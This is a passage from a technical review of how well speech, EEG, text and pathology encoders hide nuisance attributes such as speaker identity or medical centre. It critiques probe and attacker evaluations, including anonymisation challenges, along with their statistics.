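Srivastava and colleagues suggest several reasons for the contrast, including that their adversary learned to name speakers rather than compare recordings. The adversary may also have been too small, the 251 speakers too few, or the range of $\alpha$ wrong. The missing control would help show which reason is likely. The obvious remedy would be a larger adversary if the seen speakers were still recognizable, or more training speakers if only the new ones were. In the earlier example of speaker offsets, each additional seen speaker revealed at most one more dimension to remove. However, Liu and colleagues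 removed much of the speaker information about 40 new people using directions learned from 251 others, so 251 speakers are not too few for every method.

### When the attacker fails on new people

Verification can overstate how well an encoder hides identity, because the attacker also has to generalise. The attacker learns to distinguish voices in one group of people and then applies this to another group. If what it learned does not transfer, the EER rises towards 50% even if the encoder has not removed speaker identity.

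The best evidence of how large this effect can be comes from voice anonymisation, in which a system changes the voice in a recording but keeps the words. These experiments show how much a verification score depends on the attacker. They do not measure the invariance of any encoder, because the attacker works on the finished audio rather than an internal representation.

Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues (2026) describe the 2024 VoicePrivacy Challenge, a competition between voice anonymisation systems. The standard attacker uses a copy of the anonymiser to anonymise recordings of 921 people, trains a speaker recogniser on the results, and uses it to compare anonymised recordings of other people. The equal error rate (EER) was 4.6% on the original recordings and at least 40% for six of the 36 submitted systems. The highest EER, 49.5%, came from a system that transcribes the recording and reads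 the text aloud in a synthetic voice, which keeps little except the words.

The organisers then invited other teams to build better attackers. *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2025) reports results for seven anonymisers, four of which had scored an EER of at least 40%. The best attackers lowered the EER by 7 to 18 percentage points, or 25% to 44% of its original value. For six of the seven anonymisers, the best attacker was an existing speaker recogniser that one team had adapted to anonymised speech.

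The best anonymisers still offered some protection, with an EER above 25%. (The conclusion of the 2026 paper gives a figure below 20% for the four top systems, but its discussion puts them at 20% or more.) The systems also ranked differently under the stronger attackers. A weak attacker therefore overstates protection by different amounts for different systems, so its results can't reliably show which of two systems hides speakers better.

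A recent system shows how much the attacker can matter for a single anonymiser. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LiveAnon*, tested their system, which anonymises speech while the person is still talking, against several attackers:

| Attacker | EER |
|---|---|
| 2024 attacker, trained on ordinary speech | 48.75% |
| 2024 attacker, trained on anonymised speech | 32.28% |
| 2026 attacker, first trained on a large amount of converted speech, then on anonymised speech | 17.99% |

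From the first row alone, anonymity would seem nearly perfect. Kim and colleagues warn against ranking anonymisers by comparing the 2024 and 2026 scores directly, because the newer attacker is stronger. When judging attackers, however, the difference between those scores is the relevant measure.

*Improving the Speaker Anonymization Evaluation's Robustness to Target Speakers with Adversarial Learning* (Franzreb, Das and colleagues, 2025) studied why an attacker may fail to generalise. Anonymised speech contains traces of two people, the original speaker and the target speaker whose voice replaces theirs. If every recording of Anna in the attacker's training data has the same target voice, the attacker can identify her by learning to recognise that voice. This works perfectly in training but fails for new people, because the attacker has never linked their target voices to anyone.

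Franzreb and colleagues found a subtler version of the problem even though each recording received a randomly chosen target. When they limited targets to the speaker's own gender, the standard attacker's EER was close to 50%. This was suspicious because preserving someone's gender should not make them harder to recognise. On the same data, a recogniser with twice as many channels had an EER of only 22.4% against one version of the anonymiser and 17.0% against another.

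They then measured what the larger recogniser had learned from the first version. From its output, one classifier identified the target with an error rate of 8.4%, while another identified the original speaker with an error rate of 87.8%. Identifying one of 921 speakers is harder than identifying one of 100 targets, but the recogniser had clearly learned a great deal about the target voice instead of the original speaker's. They used gradient reversal to train it to discard the target voice, which here strengthened the attacker. For a different anonymiser, this lowered the EER from 17.4% to 13.9% with same-gender targets but made little difference with random targets.

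Testing an attacker on original speech does not expose this kind of failure, because the standard attacker does well there. It is more useful to test the attacker on new recordings of its own training speakers. If it recognises them after anonymisation but does not recognise new people, a high EER probably reflects the attacker's limits as much as the anonymiser's strength.

A poor attacker cannot explain a low EER, however, so the 19.56% that Srivastava and colleagues measured shows real leakage, just as a probe reliably above chance does. The attacker may have learned less well from the output of the encoder trained without an adversary, in which case the 23.07% understates that encoder's leakage. The experiment is therefore better evidence that new speakers remained recognisable than that adversarial training made them more so.

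### People hidden by the average

The EER is an average, so even with a strong attacker it may hide people who are easy to recognise. Dufour, Magron and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Per-Speaker Analysis of Re-identification Risk in Speech Anonymization*, scored 4,949 people individually. They again tested anonymised audio, in 18 settings that combined two anonymisers, three attackers, and one, three or five recordings from each person.

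In each attempt, the attacker compared a person's anonymised speech with speech from between 21 and 22,024 known people, including that person. The attempt succeeded if the closest match was the correct person. The researchers made 55 attempts per person in each setting and defined a person's linkability as the share that succeeded.

Most people had a linkability near 0 with one recording, but with five recordings most had a linkability of 1, meaning the attacker found them every time. An encoder or anonymiser that seems safe for a single recording may therefore offer little protection to someone who uses it every day.

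The people at risk also changed from one setting to another. Dufour and colleagues called someone easy to link if their score was in roughly the top quarter for that setting. Only five people were easy to link in all 18 settings, but 86.9% were in at least one. That share would have been about 99% if a quarter of the people had been chosen at random in each setting, and 25% if the same quarter had been easy to link every time. So some voices are more exposed than others, but much of the risk depends on the setting. When only the attacker changed, the lists of easy-to-link speakers overlapped by about 39% on average (the people on both lists as a share of everyone on either). When the anonymiser changed, the overlap was about 29%.

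These lists rank people within a setting, so someone who is easy to link from a single recording may still have a low score. Even so, the lists show that testing with one attacker is not enough to identify every vulnerable speaker.

### Speaker probes on current speech representations

Researchers probed the internal representations of two systems from 2026. In *Content is What Remains*, Wagner, Thallinger and colleagues (2026) built PINT, a speech tokeniser that converts speech into a sequence of symbols for a language model. They took HuBERT, a pretrained speech encoder, and trained it further on groups of recordings in which different people say the same sentence. The training objective aligns the recordings in time and penalises differences between their representations. It also pushes the representations of different words apart and requires the encoder to keep enough information to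 predict the speech sounds. Otherwise, the encoder could satisfy the penalty by giving every recording the same output.

A speaker probe scored 93.1% on HuBERT's representation and 1.2% on PINT's. The probe was an x-vector network, so it could use the order of the frames. Wagner and colleagues describe the PINT result as near-complete speaker invariance.

The paper doesn't give the number of speakers the probe had to choose from, so it is unclear how close 1.2% is to chance. The researchers say they kept 10% of the speakers in VCTK, a collection of read speech, out of PINT's training and probed held-out speakers. VCTK has 110 speakers, so the probe would have had 11 to choose from, and chance would be about 9%. An accuracy of 1.2% would be far below that and would suggest a fault in the test. If the probe covered all 110 speakers, chance would be 0.9% and the score would make sense, but the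 encoder would have trained on most of them. Until it is clear which happened, the result cannot establish near-complete invariance for unseen speakers.

The same probe scored 20.1% on a version of the encoder trained only to predict the sequence of speech sounds. Training on word content alone therefore removed much of the speaker information, as it had in Srivastava and colleagues' recogniser, and the other objectives removed more. Even with those objectives, some information about how people spoke remained, and a probe for emotion scored 32.1% with seven emotions and a neutral class, compared with 55.4% on HuBERT.

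Kim and colleagues describe the speakers in their probe test more clearly. Their anonymiser takes the words from the hidden features of a speech recogniser, which they did not train further. They used the means and standard deviations of these features over each recording to train a logistic regression to identify 40 LibriSpeech speakers. The recogniser had not been trained on any of these speakers, but the probe was trained on 80% of each speaker's recordings and tested on the rest, so the test was closed-set only for the probe. Chance accuracy is 2.5% if every speaker has the same number of recordings.

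The probe's accuracy was 28.75%, more than eleven times chance. Nobody had tried to remove speaker identity from these features, so this result measures how much of it remains after ordinary recogniser training. A nonlinear probe, or one that used the order of the frames, might recover more.

Kim and colleagues compare this with 32.50% for an earlier system's features and conclude that their own contain less information about the speaker. The evidence for that is weak. The two scores are exactly 23/80 and 26/80, so the test set may have contained only 80 recordings. If so, the difference is three recordings, which is well within sampling error. Both sets of features would still clearly leak speaker identity, because random guessing would get only about two of the 80 right.

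### Hiding identity in brain signals

Recordings of brain activity (EEG) also reveal who produced them. In *NeuroPriv*, Gomasta, Chhaglani and Shenoy (2026) consider a headset that summarizes each short window of EEG as 17 numbers, such as the power in different frequency bands, and sends them to a server. The server must determine whether the wearer is resting or doing mental arithmetic. An encoder transforms the numbers before they leave the device. It is trained with gradient reversal against three adversaries, one each for identity, gender and age.

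The researchers then trained three new attackers on the encoder's output: a support vector machine, a random forest and gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. They report the highest balanced accuracy of the three.

| What the classifier predicts | Original features | NeuroPriv | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resting or arithmetic | 0.788 | 0.781 | 0.500 |
| Identity (36 people) | 0.692 | 0.206 | 0.028 |
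| Gender | 0.858 | 0.563 | 0.500 |
| Age group | 0.789 | 0.467 | 0.333 |

NeuroPriv removed much of the information about identity with almost no loss of performance on the intended task, but attackers could still identify people with more than seven times chance accuracy. The researchers acknowledge that the removal was incomplete. They used three kinds of new attackers, which is a stronger test than continuing to train the adversary. But the test was closed-set, with the same 36 people in training and testing, so it gives no estimate of how well the method would hide the identity of a new headset user.

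The age results may also depend on testing with people who were in the training set. Gomasta and colleagues divided the data in a second way to test simpler defences. With that division, an attacker using the original features could still identify people with an accuracy of 0.718, but its accuracy for age was only 0.322, about chance. If the same people had been in the training and test sets for age, an attacker could have inferred age from identity and scored far above chance. The low score suggests that the second age test used new people, although the paper doesn't describe either division. If so, the 0.789 in the table probably came mostly from recognising individuals, and hiding identity would be enough to lower it.

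Muhaimin and Nagarajan (2026), in *Riemannian Suppression of Cross-Session Identity Leakage in Motor-Imagery EEG*, reported a harder test for known people. Their attackers trained on one recording session and had to identify the same people in another. This requires features that persist between sessions, whereas a probe tested within one session can use temporary features such as the exact position of the electrodes.

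Their method has no trained encoder. It works on the covariance matrix of each trial, which records how the signals at different electrodes vary together. Each person's matrices cluster around a personal mean $\bar C_u$. The first step moves this mean onto the mean of the whole group, $\bar C$, by multiplying the person's signals by

$$W_u = L_{\bar C}\,L_{\bar C_u}^{-1},$$

where $L_A$ is a triangular matrix with $L_A L_A^\top = A$. A signal with covariance $\bar C_u$ then has covariance $W_u \bar C_u W_u^\top = \bar C$. A second step makes the spread of each person's matrices around the mean more alike. The researchers apply both steps at less than full strength to preserve information about the task, which is to tell which movement the person is imagining. They estimate the transformation from the first session and apply it unchanged to the second.

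They tested five attackers on two data sets, with these identification accuracies before and after the transformation:

| Attacker | 9 people (chance 11.1%) | 54 people (chance 1.85%) |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine on covariances | 90.8% → 11.1% | 90.8% → 2.4% |
| The same, with average brain responses added (XDAWN) | 87.6% → 15.5% | 88.6% → 9.9% |
| Deep network on covariances | 89.9% → 15.1% | 66.1% → 1.5% |
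| Spatial filters, support vector machine | 73.2% → 15.6% | 83.5% → 2.8% |
| Spatial filters, linear classifier | 77.3% → 3.5% | 85.9% → 3.8% |

With 54 people, the deep network's accuracy fell to slightly below chance, while the XDAWN attacker was still right more than five times as often as chance. Someone who had used only the deep network would have reported complete removal. Muhaimin and Nagarajan chose the XDAWN attacker's settings on the test session, which favours it somewhat, but the attacker also scored 9.1% when they swapped the two sessions. The protection lowered accuracy on the imagined movements by 7.0 points in the smaller data set and 2.1 points in the larger one.

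The 3.5% accuracy in the last row, for nine people, is also evidence of leakage. If the trials were independent of identity, every attacker would be right about 11% of the time. An attacker with much lower accuracy must be responding to something that differs between people. The transformation may have moved people's clusters so that the attacker consistently labels one person's trials as another's.

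The researchers also let attackers pool several trials from one person. On the untransformed data, pooling raised the share of correct identifications to 100% in the smaller data set and 90.7% in the larger one. After the transformation, no pooling method beat chance by more than two percentage points. This is encouraging, given how much a few extra recordings helped attackers on anonymised speech. However, the measurement is coarse when all of a person's trials count as one decision, because one person out of 54 is 1.9 percentage points.

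Each person needs their own transformation $W_u$, so whoever releases the data must know whose recording it is and already have a session from that person. The test therefore covers new sessions from known people, since the method cannot be applied to an unseen person. NeuroPriv applies one encoder to everybody, so it can be tested on unseen people. A first test would be to train the encoder on 24 of the 36 people, train new attackers on some recordings of the other 12, and test the attackers on those 12 people's remaining recordings, with chance at 1/12. Gomasta and colleagues leave tests on new people and across sessions to future work.

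## Whether probe accuracy predicts errors on the task

When the aim is robustness, the recogniser's errors matter, and probe accuracy is only a proxy for them. Predictions may still depend on an attribute that a probe cannot predict from the representation, and an attribute that a probe can predict may cause no errors.

In the example of speaker offsets, each vector was $r = c + o_s$, where $o_s$ depends only on the speaker. A linear predictor with weights $w$ computes the score

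$$w \cdot r = w \cdot c + w \cdot o_s.$$

If $w$ is perpendicular to every offset, the last term is zero. The predictor then treats all speakers alike, even if a probe can always identify the speaker. Real speech encoders may come close to this, since Liu and colleagues found speaker and speech-sound information in nearly perpendicular directions.

It is harder for predictions to depend on an attribute that the best possible probe cannot read. If that probe's balanced accuracy is 52%, the earlier bound on the parity gap limits the gap in any yes-or-no decision to 4 percentage points. So if predictions depend heavily on the attribute but a probe scores low, either the probe was poor or its accuracy was a poor measure of what it found. But even a dependence of a few points can matter if the task demands precise answers.

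### Product reviews

Bouvier and colleagues compared probe scores with errors on reviews from Yelp and from three Amazon categories (books, electronics and music). The model had to predict whether a review was positive, and the nuisance attribute was the product. For instance, the model should not rate a review as positive just because it mentions a film that most people like. In each data set, the researchers kept the 50 products with the most reviews and sampled equal numbers of positive and negative reviews for each product.

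In the researchers' test of "generalization under target bias", the product and the label correlate only in training. They randomly chose a favoured label for each product and sampled the training data so that a share $\beta$ of each product's reviews had that label, with $\beta$ between 0.6 and 1. They then tested the model on reviews in which the product and the label were independent, and divided its accuracy on these by its accuracy on reviews with the training bias.

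Let $a_f$ be the model's average accuracy on reviews that have their product's favoured label, and $a_o$ its accuracy on the others. Its accuracy is $\beta a_f + (1-\beta)a_o$ on the biased reviews and $\tfrac12(a_f+a_o)$ on the independent ones, so removing the bias costs it

$$\left(\beta-\tfrac12\right)(a_f-a_o).$$

The model loses accuracy only if it recognises the favoured label better than the other one. Because the researchers assigned the favoured labels at random, the bias in training probably caused any such difference.

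The model lost accuracy, and the loss grew with $\beta$. The loss was also larger when the researchers discarded the reviews whose text revealed least about the product. Yet a probe trained to identify the product was less than two percentage points more accurate than always guessing the most common product. Bouvier and colleagues concluded that an apparently invariant representation does not guarantee invariant predictions.

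A margin of two points is wide when there are 50 products. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $\beta$ is 0.8 and that the model's accuracy is 95% for favoured labels and 75% for the others. Its accuracy falls from 91% to 85% when the bias disappears. On the unbiased reviews, it calls 60% of reviews positive if their product's favoured label was positive, and 40% if it was negative. Someone who sees only the model's answers can guess a product's favoured label with 60% accuracy. But if all 50 products are equally common, the same person can name the product only 2.4% of the time, compared with 2% by chance. Knowing the favoured label perfectly would raise this to only 4%. A probe for the favoured label would have been much more sensitive than a probe for the product.

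The probe may also have missed information about the product in the representation. A small classifier trained to predict the product could infer a good deal about it from the text. The sentiment model gave each word and word pair a vector of 20 numbers and averaged these vectors to form its representation. The probe had two hidden layers and trained for ten passes through the data, and the paper reports no positive control for it. The low score could mean that the averages contained little about the product or that the probe did not learn to find it. The experiment therefore shows that a near-chance score can accompany biased predictions, but it does not show that predictions can depend on an attribute the representation lacks.

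The other test, "generalization onto unknown", trains the model on 25 products and tests it on the remaining 25, with the label independent of the product throughout. Over 50 random divisions of the products, the model kept on average between 96.9% and 99.4% of its accuracy, depending on the data set and how much its text revealed about the product. The probe now had to tell reviews of seen products from reviews of unseen ones, and its accuracy was between 51.7% and 57.6%. (Chance is 50% only if the two groups have equally many reviews.)

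Probe scores were low and accuracy losses were small, but the probe scores did not predict which losses were larger. The probe scored highest, at 57.6%, on a set of Yelp reviews where the model kept 99.0% of its accuracy. The model lost the most accuracy on music reviews, where the probe scored 55.9%. These differences are small compared with the variation between random divisions. Without a less invariant model for comparison, we also cannot say that invariance kept the losses small.

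The same kind of model thus performed well on new products but worse when a familiar product's link to the label changed. The model could not have learned to favour a label for a product it had never seen.

### Bias in a physics measurement

In particle physics, a small dependence on detector conditions can distort a measurement. Pan (2026), whose shuffled and appended-code controls were examples earlier, tested whether separating physics from detector conditions better makes a measurement less biased. The network splits its representation into a physics channel, for telling signal from background, and a nuisance channel, for differences between detector conditions. Adversarial training discourages the physics channel from encoding those conditions.

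Pan uses "leakage" to mean how well a probe can predict the physics label, signal or background, from the nuisance channel, which is the reverse of leakage as defined here. On simulated decays of the Higgs boson into four leptons, splitting the representation reduced this probe's AUROC from 0.961 to 0.593. The network's own AUROC, from the physics channel, stayed at about 0.989.

Pan's other probe had to identify one of five artificial detector conditions, and the shuffled and appended-code controls showed that it was working. On the real labels, it scored only 0.247 from the nuisance channel, where chance is 0.20, so the channel meant to encode the conditions contained little information about them. The original embeddings also contained little, since a probe on them scored 0.238.

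Pan measured bias on a different data set, in which the network had to recognise particle jets from top quarks. A physicist who wants to know how much signal there is sorts the events by the network's score, here into 20 bins, and fits the counts. The expected count in bin $i$ is

$$n_i = \mu\,s_i(\theta) + b_i(\theta),$$

where $s_i$ and $b_i$ are the simulated signal and background, $\theta$ allows for an error in the energy scale, and $\mu$ is the signal strength. Pan created test data with a true $\mu$ of 1 under three detector conditions that the fit had no parameter for. The bias was the largest value of $|\hat\mu - 1|$ across the three, where $\hat\mu$ is the fitted signal strength.

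Across 18 trained models, the rank correlation between this bias and the probe's AUROC was 0.036, close to zero. In three of the six comparisons where the AUROC fell by at least 0.05, the bias did not fall. Pan then fixed the models, the settings and the criteria for success before opening a new portion of the data, and trained each kind of network from three random seeds:

| Seed | Fall in the probe's AUROC | Bias, single representation | Bias, split representation |
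|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 0.336 | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| 42 | 0.319 | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| 43 | 0.318 | 0.9% | 0.6% |

The separation improved greatly in all three cases, but the bias rose in two of them. Pan suggests that the fit depends heavily on the few bins with the highest scores, where a small change in the counts can look like extra signal, whereas the probe averages over all events. In a secondary experiment, Pan trained the network directly to reduce errors in the binned counts. The largest bias fell in five of six cases, from 1.4% to 0.9% on average.

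These results support Pan's claim that better separation does not reliably reduce bias, but they do not show that it has no effect on average. Pan's criterion was that bias fail to improve in at least one of the three cases, which would happen about half the time even if better separation reduced bias in 80% of cases. The study also leaves open whether detector conditions that remain readable in the physics channel predict bias, because its main probe read only the channel that the classifier ignores.

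### Medical centres in tissue images

Images of stained tissue differ between hospitals because laboratories use different stains, procedures and scanners. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) tested ten foundation models, large pretrained encoders meant for reuse across tasks, on 2,000 small images from five medical centres, covering five types of cancer. Logistic regression on the models' representations identified the centre with 93% to 99% accuracy and the cancer type with 69% to 83% accuracy. Always guessing the most common centre or cancer type would have been 25% accurate.

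To find out which of the two mattered more in a representation, the researchers looked at the 50 nearest neighbours of each image and defined the Robustness Index:

$$R_k = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathbf 1(y_{ij}=y_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathbf 1(z_{ij}=z_i)}.$$

Here $y_i$ and $z_i$ are the cancer type and centre of image $i$, $y_{ij}$ and $z_{ij}$ are those of its $j$-th neighbour, and $k$ is 50. The top line counts neighbours with the same cancer type, and the bottom line counts neighbours from the same centre. Only one model, Virchow2, had an index above 1, at 1.2. Phikon-v2 had the lowest index that the researchers discuss, at 0.74.

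An index of 1 is hard to interpret. An encoder that arranged these images at random would score about 1, because two random images share a cancer type 21% of the time and a centre equally often. An encoder that grouped the images perfectly by both would also score 1. One that grouped them perfectly by cancer type and ignored the centre would score about 4, not the infinity that the paper gives as the ideal, because some neighbours would share a centre by chance.

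The index also measures something different from a probe. Virchow2 has a higher index than its predecessor, Virchow (1.2 against 0.93), yet logistic regression identified the centre more accurately from Virchow2's vectors (95.7% against 93.2%). The centre can have less influence on which images are close together and still be easy to identify from the vectors.

De Jong and colleagues then examined a classifier that gives each image the most common cancer type among its neighbours. When it was wrong, they checked which centre the neighbours with the wrong type came from. They used breast and colon cancer, for which all five centres had supplied images, so 20% of these neighbours would come from the image's own centre if the representation did not depend on the centre. The share was above 20% for every model, and for Phikon-v2 it exceeded 95% among the closest neighbours.

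The researchers attribute the errors to the centre, but this comparison does not show that the centre caused them. If an encoder groups images by centre, most neighbours come from the same centre whether their cancer type is right or wrong. An image with too little visible tissue to identify the cancer would also have same-centre neighbours of the wrong type. Images that this classifier got wrong with same-centre neighbours were also harder for logistic regression, but ambiguous images would be hard for both. A more direct test would be to remove the same-centre images from the training set and check whether the errors disappear.

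Models whose representations predicted the centre more accurately also tended to predict cancer type more accurately. Phikon-v2 scored highest on both, with 99.3% for centre and 83.0% for cancer type. De Jong and colleagues suspect that some of the accuracy on cancer type comes from recognising the centre, which is possible because not every centre supplied every cancer type. They could not tell from these data, since the test images came from the same five centres as the training images.

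Ebbert and Della Corte (2025) did test on new sources in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*, though their nuisance attribute was the individual slide. They used seven encoders to grade prostate cancer in small images from nine slides, each from a different patient, and held out one slide at a time. HistoEncoder had both the most readable slide identity (90.3%) and the highest accuracy on unseen slides (59.7%). Virchow2 had less readable slide identity (81.0%) but also lower accuracy on unseen slides (47.2%). Ebbert and Della Corte conclude that encoding less slide information is necessary but not sufficient for robust performance, but HistoEncoder's result is evidence that it is not necessary.

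But it is weak evidence, because HistoEncoder was pretrained on prostate tissue and received larger images than the other encoders. Virchow2's accuracy is also close to the roughly 46% that a classifier would get by always choosing the most common grade, calculated from the patch counts in the paper.

In July 2026, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) reported an attempt to change the encoders themselves, in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*. They trained ten models further to make them less sensitive to scanners and stains. They measured the result with PathoROB, a benchmark with its own version of the Robustness Index on different data. (Virchow2 scores 0.858 on it before fine-tuning, so the values are not comparable with those of de Jong and colleagues.)

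The average index rose from 0.72 to 0.87, and it rose for every model. Performance on other tasks mostly improved as well:

| Benchmark | Average before | Average after | Models that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene expression from images (correlation) | 0.398 | 0.411 | 9 of 10 |
| Tasks on small images (sum of ranks, lower is better) | 62 | 49 | 8 of 10 |
| Tasks on whole slides (average score) | 54.9 | 56.6 | 10 of 10 |

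The exceptions were small. GenBio-PathFM lost 0.002 on gene expression, and on small images H0-mini did slightly worse and AquaViT stayed the same.

The effect also reached centres absent from fine-tuning. When the researchers clustered Phikon-v2's vectors for five such Dutch centres, the agreement between clusters and centres fell from 0.46 to 0.01, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement between clusters and the presence of cancer rose from 0.00 to 0.67. The centre therefore no longer dominated the arrangement of the vectors, but a probe might still be able to predict it from them. The paper doesn't report the accuracy of such a probe.

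Filiot and colleagues think that removing scanner and stain differences made the biological signal easier for later classifiers to find. Comparing each model before and after fine-tuning is better evidence than comparing different models, but fine-tuning also gave every model extra training. Training the models for the same extra time without the push towards invariance would show how much that contributed. The gains in the index and in the whole-slide score also do not match closely. Phikon-v2's index rose by 0.34 and its whole-slide score by 1.7 points, while Midnight-12k gained twice as many points with half the rise in the index. The researchers acknowledge that the index does not directly measure how well a model performs a specific task after a change of laboratory.

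### Erasing identity from brain recordings

Removing an attribute from the output of a fixed encoder makes its effect easier to isolate. Lin, Wu and Jung did this with three pretrained EEG encoders, LaBraM, CBraMod and REVE, in *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models* (June 2026). They used LEACE to give every person the same average vector, then compared classifiers trained on the vectors before and after erasure.

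The clearest results come from 36 people, each recorded both at rest and while doing mental arithmetic. The classifier had to tell the two states apart in people it had not been trained on.

| Encoder | Identity, linear probe | Identity after erasure, linear probe | Identity after erasure, nonlinear probe | Change in task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaBraM | 79.6% | 0.0% | 1.6% | +12.0 points |
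| CBraMod | 70.5% | 0.0% | 2.5% | +6.0 points |
| REVE | 99.5% | 0.0% | 3.3% | +7.4 points |

Before erasure, identity was much more readable from REVE than from LaBraM, yet both encoders gave a task accuracy of 75.5%, so the probe's score did not predict which would do better. Erasing identity still helped with all three encoders, so the identity information had been interfering with classification.

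Lin and colleagues describe the linear probe's 0.0% accuracy after erasure as chance, but chance for 36 people is 2.8%. The lower score suggests that they fitted the erasure on all the recordings, including those used to test the probe. Every person's vectors would then have the same mean. If the mean of a person's training vectors lies slightly to one side of that point, the mean of their test vectors must lie on the other, and the probe is wrong every time.

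If the erasure was fitted on data that included the people used to test the task classifier, it used their own recordings, both at rest and during arithmetic, to remove their personal offsets. This may account for some of the gain in task accuracy, and a new headset user might not have provided any recordings. Fitting the erasure only on the training group would show how much of the gain remains, and erasing the same number of random directions would show how much of it comes from having fewer dimensions.

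The benefit also depended on the task. Accuracy rose by 4 to 27 points with every encoder in three further data sets, where earlier research had found a brain signal for the task that is common to most people. In two data sets without such an established signal, accuracy fell in five of six cases, by as much as 18 points. Lin and colleagues count 12 improvements out of 12 for tasks with an established signal and report a p-value of 0.0002. But the three encoders shared the same data, so the 12 results are not independent. Counting each data set once would give four improvements out of four and a p-value of 0.06.

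After linear erasure, other probes could sometimes still detect identity. On recordings made before and after a night without sleep, a nonlinear probe still identified 36 people from REVE's vectors with 56.4% accuracy. Task accuracy with REVE nevertheless rose by 7.4 points, from near chance.

This experiment is impossible for some tasks. For example, a diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease is the same in all of a person's recordings, so patients differ from healthy people in their personal averages. Giving everyone the same average to remove identity also removes the diagnosis.

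Researchers usually guard against reliance on identity by testing on people who were absent from training. On one chronic stress data set, for example, an earlier evaluation that used recordings of the same people in both training and testing reported a balanced accuracy of 90%. When Lin and colleagues kept the people separate, the three encoders scored between 43% and 50%, no better than guessing.

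Keeping the people in the training and test sets separate stops a classifier from recognising a person and recalling their diagnosis, but the classifier can still rely on a lasting personal trait that happens to be more common among the patients. If the patients in a study are older than the healthy volunteers, a classifier can learn signs of age, which will also help it with new people from the same study. LaBraM's vectors gave a balanced accuracy of 81% for Alzheimer's disease in people absent from training. This result could reflect a real sign of the disease, a trait specific to this group of patients, or both. Recording more sessions from the same people would not separate these explanations, because each person's diagnosis would stay the same. Lin and colleagues recommend checking instead whether the features the classifier uses match independent physiological evidence of the disease.
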